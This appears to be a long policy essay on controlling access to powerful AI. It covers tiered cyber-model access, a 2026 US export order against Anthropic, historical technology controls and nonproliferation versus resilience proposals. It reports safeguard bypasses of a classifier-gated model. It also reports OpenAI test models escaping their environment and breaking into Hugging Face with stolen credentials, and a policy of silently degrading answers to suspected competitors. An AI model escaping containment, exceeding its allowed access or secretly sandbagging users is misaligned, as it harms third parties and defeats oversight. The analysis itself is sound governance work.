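On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5, while only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, checked each conversation with Fable 5. If a request seemed to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The company kept records of all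 use for 30 days, even for business customers who normally had stricter privacy terms.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. They intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate differed greatly between users. A biologist would get the older model for most professional questions, while a novelist might never notice the classifiers. Anthropic planned a separate programme for selected biologists.

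The public version is weaker only on certain subjects, whereas Selective Availability degraded the civilian GPS signal for everyone. Most users therefore lose very little. But anyone who gets past the classifiers has the full-strength model, so safety depends on how well the classifiers work.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI had begun vetting security workers in February. The same request, such as to find flaws in some code, can come from the code's owner or from an attacker, so OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) proposed judging the person as well as the request. CyberScoop described three levels of access in place by May. Ordinary customers used GPT-5.5, security professionals used it with fewer restrictions for defensive work, and a small group tested a specialised version called GPT-5.5-Cyber.

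In August OpenAI reorganised its programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. McCann (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* that OpenAI recommended the Blue tier to most defenders and reserved a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for the Red tier. Days earlier OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, because the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability in tests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still struggling with models that refused legitimate work.

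### Who qualifies now

Anthropic has since greatly broadened access. From August, customers of its business service could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but could not give it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting people steer the model, so a user who receives only a patch poses much less risk. A patch can still help an attacker find the flaw in the old code, but here the code's owner sees the patch first.

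On 6 October the company opened its strongest models to applications in three tiers. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Default limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Studying malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
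| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a paid account, government photo ID and a description of their security work. A company applying for the Red Team tier must also run background checks and prove its experience, for example with professional certificates or public credit for finding a flaw. The US government helps review every application for the Specialized tier, which Glasswing's existing members join automatically.

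An independent bug hunter can now apply for a kind of model that about 50 organisations had in April. Loosening access makes sense, because attackers can download GLM-5.3 and restricting Mythos models now holds back defenders more than it did in the spring. But a two-day identity check is much weaker vetting than choosing partners one at a time, and mainly ensures that the company knows whom to ban or report.

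Anthropic says it may refuse organisations in places where a government could force them to share access, and that it is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police agencies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days but, like scientists refused by a DNA supplier, have no outside body to appeal to. The company can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

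### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5's public release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any foreign person to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report had reached the government.

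According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the danger. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone.

Events then moved quickly:

- On 23 June an American customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order.
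- On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. A set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got it back first.
- On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for its other partners.

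The government had reason to worry. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. On 2 June the company had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed strong enough safeguards, but a week later it declared its own good enough. In a short test, AISI had also made progress towards a method that would defeat the safeguards broadly. An official who then heard of a weakness could not immediately know how extensive it was. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible.

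Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack in Amazon's report. It argued that if every developer had to recall a product over such a finding, nearly all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a transparent process. Anthropic has a stake in the results of these tests, but the government has published no evidence against them.

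The order also did not match the problem. Americans could exploit the weakness as easily as foreigners, and could have kept doing so if Anthropic had been able to tell the two groups apart. Vetted defenders already had Mythos 5 with its hacking safeguards lifted, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. Restricting foreigners makes more sense if the government mainly feared that a hostile intelligence service would get the model. The letter did cite that risk, but it restricted Canadians and Chinese alike.

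To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. A letter to a single company had helped secure these commitments, which no law required. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026) in *Fortune*. That wording could cover much more than repairing a safeguard.

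In February the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which led some people to suspect that the government was singling the company out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* suggests that officials could end this speculation by explaining what the danger was and whether other models shared it. An announcement by another AI developer on 26 June is some evidence against the suspicion. The developer said that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models to a small group of partners first.

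Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have since begun drafting a common scale for such weaknesses. It would score how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find out about. A shared scale might have shortened the argument in June, but the companies drafting it have a commercial interest in it because it would keep their own products on sale.

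### Is using a model an export?

Under American export controls, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for something the general rules do not cover, as it did here.

Nobody had used this power on an AI service before. The letter relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on new technology essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

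A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department the power to regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. Even the encryption rules of the 1990s covered only the export of encryption tools, whereas the June letter treated using a program on American computers as receiving the program.

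The department's best reply is probably that foreign competitors could copy the models by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that the rules on deemed exports leave out the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. This comparison does not settle the matter, because distillation may be a more practical way of copying. But distillation requires a great many questions, so the risk could justify limits on bulk use far more easily than a ban on one Canadian employee asking about a contract.

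The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual answer from a model might be controlled technology if someone needed it to make a controlled item. But the letter named the two models, not any particular kind of answer. Overall, the government's legal case looks weak. Because the department withdrew the order, the courts may never rule on it, and another company could receive a similar letter.

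### What the order meant for allies

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning and had no claim under their contracts. They conclude that the producing country can withdraw access within days, whatever its alliances. Europe and China built their own navigation satellites because they feared that the United States might deny them GPS. In June 2026 the United States did order that access to AI models be denied, with no exception for allies.

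Few allies could respond by building their own frontier models, because the United States and China have most of the computing power needed. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional projects, and open-weight models running on a country's own computers. Those open-weight models would keep working if the US government ordered access cut off, but the best ones are Chinese, which brings political risks.

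The immediate harm was probably small, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and most break-ins still exploit basic failures. But the dependence has continued, since a European team that wants to use the Specialized tier to test a power grid must pass a review in which the US government takes part.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A company that keeps a model for internal use only does not have to choose which customers get access. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, the two companies had found these models hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

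OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold models back.

Restricting a model to internal use prevents customers from misusing it and competitors from distilling it by asking it questions. But a spy or an employee could still steal the weights, and the model itself could do damage. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face without any customer's involvement. They had been running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated, and they obtained login credentials and found a previously unknown software flaw during the break-in. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and note that rules about public release would not have addressed either mistake.

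Withholding a model also denies it to defenders, who would get no equivalent of Glasswing before someone else built a similar model. Meanwhile, only the developer could use it to speed up its research or find flaws in anyone's software. In terms of the invented model at the start, withholding the AI model brings the number of holders close to one and makes the outcome depend on how trustworthy that holder is. Even a single company is in practice more than one holder, since many employees may be able to use the model.

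Outsiders know less about a model that a company uses only internally. When a company prepares a release, AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and private testers can examine the model first, and customers soon find faults that the testers missed. Anthropic's voluntary promise to give the government early access concerns testing "before broad release", so it is unclear what Anthropic has committed to do if it plans no release.

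The government also has a conflict of interest as an inspector, because it might want the model for intelligence or military use. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing, but six months later it was still deciding most applications itself. Shevlane observes that under structured access, governments could regulate companies' decisions or another organisation could make them. Researchers could also study a private model through a controlled connection without receiving its weights. Inspectors could use the same kind of connection to examine a model that has no customers, provided that the company discloses the model's existence.

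A 2025 California law requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The developers write the assessments themselves, and the law gives the office no power to test the models. Employees are therefore the most likely to notice if a company misuses a secret model, but they work for the company and often own shares in it.

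## Why some arrangements lasted and others failed

Project Glasswing gave its partners a head start of about four months, while Tokugawa officials kept track of Japan's village guns for some 250 years. The table compares the main arrangements but leaves out Ottoman printing, because historians disagree about whether the sultans banned it. In the table, "cost of copying" means what outsiders needed to get the same capability without permission.

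| Arrangement | What it controlled | Control point | Cost of copying | How long it lasted | What weakened or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English press licensing | Who could print, and what | Presses, type and the printers' guild | High: a press, type and trained workers | 1557–1695, with gaps | Anger at the guild's monopoly |
| Catholic indexes | Particular authors and titles | Printers in Catholic territory | Low for a printer across the border | Clear effects for a few decades from 1544 | Protestant presses, smuggling |
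| Tokugawa gun control | Gunsmiths and village guns | Approved smiths, village registers | Moderate: a skilled smith | About 250 years | Hidden guns, then foreign rifles |
| US machine-gun register | Automatic weapons | Makers, dealers and the register | Once high, now low | 92 years so far | Conversion devices, 3D printing |
| Clipper and key recovery | Encryption that police could not read | Makers of chips and software | Almost nothing | 1993 to 1997 or 2000 | Distrust, lost foreign sales |
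| 40-bit export limit | Strength of exported encryption | American software companies | Almost nothing | Under ten years | Faster computers, foreign products |
| Crypto AG | Strength of other governments' ciphers | One Swiss supplier | High for most foreign ministries | 1970–2018 | Suspicion, then the owners' exit |
| Selective Availability | Accuracy of civilian GPS | American satellites | Low for local corrections, billions for a rival network | 1990–2000, with a gap | Correction stations, civilian demand |
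| American atomic secrecy | Bomb designs and methods | Laboratories and uranium ore | Very high | 1945–1949 | Soviet research and spying |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Material for bombs | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Very high | 56 years so far | Secret suppliers, withdrawal, stalled disarmament |
| DNA order screening | Dangerous sequences | DNA suppliers | Low if another supplier fills the order | About 20 years so far, mostly voluntary | Suppliers that do not screen, benchtop machines |
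| Project Glasswing | Advanced hacking ability | Anthropic's own service | Little, once a rival publishes a similar model | Four months | GLM-5.3 |

### Five possible explanations

Five features might explain why some of these arrangements lasted longer than others. The entries below are rough judgements, and a historian could dispute several of them.

| Arrangement | Physical bottleneck | Few rival suppliers or jurisdictions | Lawful users lose little | Private profit from enforcement | Fixed threshold |
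|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English press licensing | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Catholic indexes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tokugawa gun control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| US machine-gun register | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Clipper and key recovery | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 40-bit export limit | No | No | No | No | No |
| Crypto AG | Partly | No | Customers thought so | Partly | Partly |
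| Selective Availability | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| American atomic secrecy | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| NPT | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| DNA order screening | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Project Glasswing | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

All five arrangements that lasted more than forty years had at least a partial physical bottleneck. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Only encryption lacked a physical asset that governments could control, and Vermeer treats it as the cautionary tale. But a bottleneck did not ensure that an arrangement would last. The United States owned every GPS satellite, yet Selective Availability lasted only ten years because people could correct the errors it introduced without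 access to the satellites. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, even though bomb material was extremely hard to make in 1945.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, doubts that the bottleneck still works even for the bomb. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that access to technology stopped holding countries back in the 1970s and 1980s, and that 14 countries had acquired gas centrifuges with few people and modest technical means. MIT News adds that existing controls would not have stopped the programmes he studied. Kemp therefore wants institutions that address governments' reasons for wanting a bomb.

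Kemp's argument fits the two dozen or so countries that have some of the necessary capability but no bomb, though it fits Libya badly, because Libya bought centrifuge equipment and never got it working. The bottleneck probably explains the bomb's slow early spread better than it explains why so few countries have built one since.

The shoguns' restrictions lasted partly because they controlled Japan's foreign trade and so faced few rival suppliers. Rivals undermined the Catholic indexes and the 40-bit limit on American encryption exports, because Protestant towns printed what Catholic towns would not and foreign companies sold the encryption that American ones could not export. Crypto AG is the clearest exception, because it always had competitors but its customers saw no reason to look for another supplier. DNA screening has also survived among hundreds of suppliers, though partly because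 it is optional. With AI, a single rival is enough to undermine a restriction if it publishes its model's weights.

Controls tend to last longer when lawful users lose little. Japanese farmers kept guns for scaring off boar, and Americans can still buy most guns that are not automatic. English press licensing is an exception, since it lasted more than a century while readers overpaid for bad editions and a few stationers kept the best-selling books to themselves. But the readers were scattered, and the guild won over the leader of the excluded printers by giving him a share. Whether people can organise, as the American software industry could, seems to matter more than how much they lose.

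Vermeer would add agreement about norms to the list. In 1979 the National Security Agency (NSA) opened talks with academics, which led to a consensus that some official review of encryption research was legitimate. The consensus broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption and companies felt excluded from the government's decisions. This suggests that agreement was easy in 1979 mainly because few people outside government had a use for encryption.

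Private businesses can help enforce restrictions, but usually only the parts they profit from. London's stationers cared more about pirated almanacs than about heretical pamphlets. Similarly, an AI company has a strong commercial reason to guard its weights but much less reason to turn away a paying customer. The NPT has lasted without this commercial support. Nuclear exporters often lose sales because of the rules around it, so governments have had to enforce them.

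Whether a technical threshold stayed fixed is the best, though imperfect, predictor of whether an arrangement lasted. A nuclear bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas cheaper computers made 40-bit encryption keys useless within a few years. The Clipper chip is an exception, because it failed even though its 80-bit keys stayed strong enough throughout. Kemp also writes that bomb technology has stood still while countries' own abilities have grown, so more of them can reach the same threshold.

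Thresholds for AI go out of date much faster. The Diffusion Rule would have covered private models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Suppose the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated. Two years later, after three halvings, a model with the same ability would need

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

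operations, which is far below the limit. The limit would also catch more and more models as developers' budgets grew, including many that were no longer remarkable.

### How middle positions fail

Circumvention is the most visible kind of failure but often the least serious, because the rule still restrains people who comply and officials can close particular gaps, as American officials did with the rule on gun kits. DNA screening has several gaps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that customers can split a dangerous order into fragments, and that regulators have no binding system to verify that anyone screens orders.

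A technical limit can become obsolete even if everyone obeys it. Faster computers made 40-bit encryption keys worthless, and stricter enforcement could not have made them secure again. Officials can only reset such a limit or drop it, and they tend to act late, as the US government did with its 56-bit limit.

A control can also work as intended and still fail because people stop trusting whoever runs it. Europe released the main funding for Galileo after the United States had stopped degrading GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances of continued access are never fully credible, and that those about AI are weaker still because AI companies also have obligations to shareholders and creditors. They report that after the June 2026 order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Drawing on research by Henry Farrell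 and Abraham Newman, they argue that coercion drives customers to look for alternatives, especially when it is repeated. Promises do little to prevent this unless the government gives up the ability to break them, as the United States eventually did with GPS.

Commercial pressure often accompanies distrust, but it comes from lost sales, as with the encryption limits and DNA screening. On 22 July 2026 a trade group representing 179 founders and companies asked the US government to preserve access to open-weight models already available worldwide. Commercial pressure can also favour restriction. Woodward and Rogoyski note that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to private models, were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week. Both sides may believe their security arguments, but each was also defending its business.

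In other cases the control lasts and the controller's powers grow. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as one of the conditions for getting American chips and a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. Woodward and Rogoyski expect access to models to become a bargaining tool in the same way. They also report that an executive order in June 2026 created a standing process for government review of frontier models before release, and that other leading developers have reportedly let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Some review of dangerous models is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell when an official has gone beyond the original purpose unless the criteria are published. The June order against Anthropic had no published criteria.

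A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. Stricter enforcement may reduce circumvention but also give people better reasons to distrust the authority. Catching every hidden gun or unscreened order requires searches, records and informants, which the authority can then use for other purposes.

### Lasting and doing good

How long a control lasts is weak evidence of whether it prevents more harm than it causes. English press licensing lasted well over a century, and few people today would want it back. Glasswing's head start lasted only four months, but Mozilla used the time to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox.

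Vermeer defines a governance failure as a bad outcome caused by a breach of controls. This definition leaves out the harm that controls do when they work. The Roman Index did most of its damage to scholarship where printers obeyed it. Export limits on encryption continued to do damage after they ended. Vermeer links the old, weak encryption to the flaws in web browsers and to vulnerabilities revealed in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard for public safety organisations.

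*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines both the benefits and the harms of wartime patent secrecy. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, then lifted all the orders at once when the war ended. The orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also limited commercial use of the inventions, held back later work that would have built on them, and led the affected companies to patent in other fields. These harms may have been justified during a world war, but the companies' shift to other fields lasted until at least 1960.

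Among the long-lived arrangements, the NPT has the best claim to have done good, because even a small reduction in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh a great deal of unfairness. But this argument depends on how terrible such a war would be, and nobody can measure how much the treaty has reduced the chance of one.

### How much can a few famous cases prove?

Twelve cases are too few to settle which explanation is right. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations never occur in the table and nobody can isolate the effect of each feature. Most outcomes also had several causes. For example, by the time the White House gave up its encryption limits, it faced faster computers, foreign competitors, defeats in court and a hostile House of Representatives.

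Famous cases are also more likely to be chosen. The Clipper chip is famous because it failed in public, but a secret that nobody has uncovered cannot appear in any table. Most people would have left out Crypto AG before its secret came out in 2020. Cheating can also stay hidden. Vermeer counts the 1975 Asilomar conference as a success. Biologists there agreed on rules for resuming some genetic engineering experiments after a voluntary pause. A Soviet delegation joined the consensus, although the Soviet government was by then building up a secret biological weapons programme.

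In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people are too pessimistic about restraint because they remember failures of arms control and forget weapons that nobody built, such as the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many need much more investigation. Some clearly do, such as the supposed 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, which the village gun counts contradict. He also suggests that early electric cars lost out because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries are an obvious rival explanation.

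Many of Maas's cases also involve technologies that nobody finished. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because people who copy it already know that it works and what it is good for. Teller's unbuilt bomb is therefore poor evidence about controlling an existing AI model, though it may be better evidence about preventing a new one from being built.

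Vermeer concludes that AI "is like all these examples, and none of them", and repeats Maas's warning that half the lessons of history are wrong and nobody knows which half. He thinks the right precedent for an AI system depends on how dangerous it is, how much it costs to build, and whether it needs physical assets that governments can monitor.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is more positive. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that such comparisons can help even when the technologies differ greatly. They supply concepts such as deterrence, help identify approaches that are likely to fail, and make radical proposals easier to discuss. Identifying likely failures is the most persuasive of these uses. Diplomats once seriously discussed the Baruch Plan, but that is not evidence that a similar plan for AI would work.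 Hatz's selection also favours the comparison, since her criteria would have excluded a paper that rejected it and recommended nothing. She does report the main objections to the method: nobody can rerun history without the bomb, there was only one nuclear age, and the surviving records may be biased.

### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

A single AI model has far more uses than any of the earlier technologies. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and that it has no separate mode for peaceful uses. They exaggerate the contrast with nuclear technology by drawing hard lines between its peaceful and harmful uses, since enrichment and reprocessing plants can serve both. But a centrifuge has only a few uses, whereas a ban on a general AI model can deprive lawful users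 of a great deal, including help with contracts, lessons and computer code.

AI capabilities also change within months. Tokugawa officials could apply much the same gun rules for generations because Japanese guns hardly improved, whereas Anthropic greatly loosened its limits on hacking models within six months. Vermeer describes a dilemma that the writer David Collingridge identified in 1980. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but its effects become clear only once changing it is hard. AI may reach that stage in less time than lawmakers need to pass a law. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money along the way, which is not true of AI.

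A developer can withdraw an AI service remotely. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted trade with the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that COCOM controlled machines and blueprints, whereas the June 2026 order cut off a service that people were already using. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. GPS is the closest precedent, although an AI company can also refuse a single customer or one kind of request. None of these controls work on weights that people have downloaded.

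AI systems can also act on their own. A rifle or a cipher machine does nothing until somebody uses it. A virus spreads without help, but it cannot plan a way out of a laboratory. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face found a way out of their test. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people running the test. They object to news reports that the models had "gone rogue", because they argue that the models were following OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system. They may be right about the blame, but the break-in could happen without anybody choosing Hugging Face as a target. The earlier controls mostly reduced danger by limiting who held a capability or what those people could do with it. An AI system that can act on its own may be dangerous even if its only holder is careful and well-meaning.

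## Proposals for who should have access to powerful AI

Nearly everyone who writes about access to AI agrees that terrorists should not get a model that could help them make a pandemic virus. They disagree about how long anyone can prevent this, and about who would gain power from the attempt. Some want to keep dangerous models from malicious people for as long as possible, while others would use a short delay to prepare for the models' arrival. Some want to spread AI widely so that nobody can dominate it, and others would accept powerful AI being held by a few if the public had more say over them.

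### Denying dangerous AI to terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, set out a detailed plan for AI *nonproliferation*, a term they borrow from nuclear policy. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers. Their argument has four steps:

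1. Advanced AI could let a small group build a biological weapon or disable a power grid.
2. Threats of retaliation can restrain governments, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments must limit what terrorists are able to do.
3. Governments and companies can guard the chips that AI needs, the weights of dangerous models, and the services through which strangers use them.
4. No single barrier has to be perfect, because each one makes up for weaknesses in the others.

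Under some proposals, governments would control advanced chips much as they control enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its location by timing signals from several known places, and shut down if it had been moved to a country where it wasn't allowed.

Their plan for weights is less ambitious. They want companies to keep weights from terrorists and from employees who might publish them on principle, but they think it is implausible to keep them from a superpower's spies. At most American AI companies, they write, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing these researchers would do more harm than good. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one of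 them lasting dominance. The plan therefore leaves powerful AI with several governments.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks because attackers don't always have to pass all three barriers. If they did, and each barrier stopped nine in ten, only one in a thousand would succeed. But somebody who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need to steal weights or deceive a company's service. They need only chips, which anyone can rent by the hour. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams in a US government test (CNAS, 2026).

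Chip controls meet two of the conditions that helped earlier restrictions last, since chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Hendrycks and his co-authors also point to a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. That is a good reason to expect chip controls to slow anyone who wants the best model in the world, but a terrorist only needs one good enough for an attack.

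### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks. She bases her objection to nonproliferation on the difference between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at any time, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, while any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper after somebody first achieves it.

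She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. If training costs fell threefold each year, as in the earlier illustration, a model that took $100 million to train would cost about $137,000 after six years, and stopping people from training one would mean supervising small businesses.

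Real prices have followed a similar pattern. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and that two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3 required.

Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer is longer if developers wait before publishing weights, or if researchers recognise a dangerous capability earlier. She suggests using it, for example, to help power and water companies rebuild their security, develop a universal flu vaccine and stockpile protective equipment, though she calls these examples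 a sketch by a non-specialist.

Hendrycks and his co-authors are closer to this position than Toner suggests. She reads them as wanting to deny access indefinitely, but they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to make society more resilient. Toner supports short delays and thinks chip controls may be useful for limiting who can train frontier models. The two sides still disagree about how intrusive the controls should become as the capability gets cheaper. The historical record supports Toner on this point, because limits that technical progress keeps eroding have usually failed, as the 40-bit limit on encryption did.

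She acknowledges that if AI progresses very fast, several new threats might arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, and she is pessimistic about how society would cope. A new technique might also suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. She does not extend her argument to loss of control over AI itself. People have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than they are. A buffer also doesn't protect against a model that does damage before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

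Biology may be the hardest case. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worried in July 2026 that capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even if everything went well. If so, a delay of a few months would do little good unless work on defences had already begun.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that the median death toll of the attacks in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. This record is only somewhat reassuring, because most of those attackers were bad at biology and a good enough model would help with that.

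### Resilience

Bernardi and colleagues try to organise the many kinds of preparation by where they act in a sequence of five stages: a capability is developed, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Access controls act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the rest.

In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company could protect itself in several ways that don't depend on which model the criminal used. It could make its employees' names and addresses harder to find, so that the attack is harder to attempt. It could train staff to spot such emails and require a second person to approve access, so that the attack fails more often. It could also keep some false documents among the real ones, so that buyers of the stolen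 files cannot trust them.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, want most of the effort to go into defences like these. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on one control point, so a discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it overnight. The damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences.

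Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence is the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. For years, anyone has been able to download "fuzzers", programs that feed other software large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. These tools search far faster than people can, and they became a standard part of defence because software makers could run them too. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and recall teenagers taking major shopping sites offline.

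They also ask supporters of nonproliferation how far restrictions should go. Permanently blocking a dangerous capability would mean restricting open-weight models, and perhaps ordinary customers' use of private ones. A government with those powers could decide what AI research people may publish. This is a fair challenge, but it does not count against a proposal to delay one type of model by six months.

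Resilience is difficult because it requires many people to do their part. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at this kind of work and has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support. Restricting a few companies is tempting because one official can order it. Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, but his argument doesn't depend on open models being safe.

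Resilience does not depend on the conditions that kept earlier restrictions working, because it does not deny anyone a capability. A foreign rival cannot undermine a hospital's backups by publishing a better model. But people neglect even easy fixes, as website operators did when they left export-grade encryption enabled.

### Open weights as a check on power

Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) argues that AI is becoming as basic to the economy as electricity or railways, so whoever controls access to it will decide who can do research and start businesses. A few private companies are acquiring that control, largely because training a frontier model can cost billions of dollars. Konwinski writes that "good intentions are not a governance system," so he considers this concentration dangerous even if the companies' leaders mean well.

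Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing models. Researchers objected, and the company changed course. He thinks the decision mattered less than the company's assumption that it had the right to decide.

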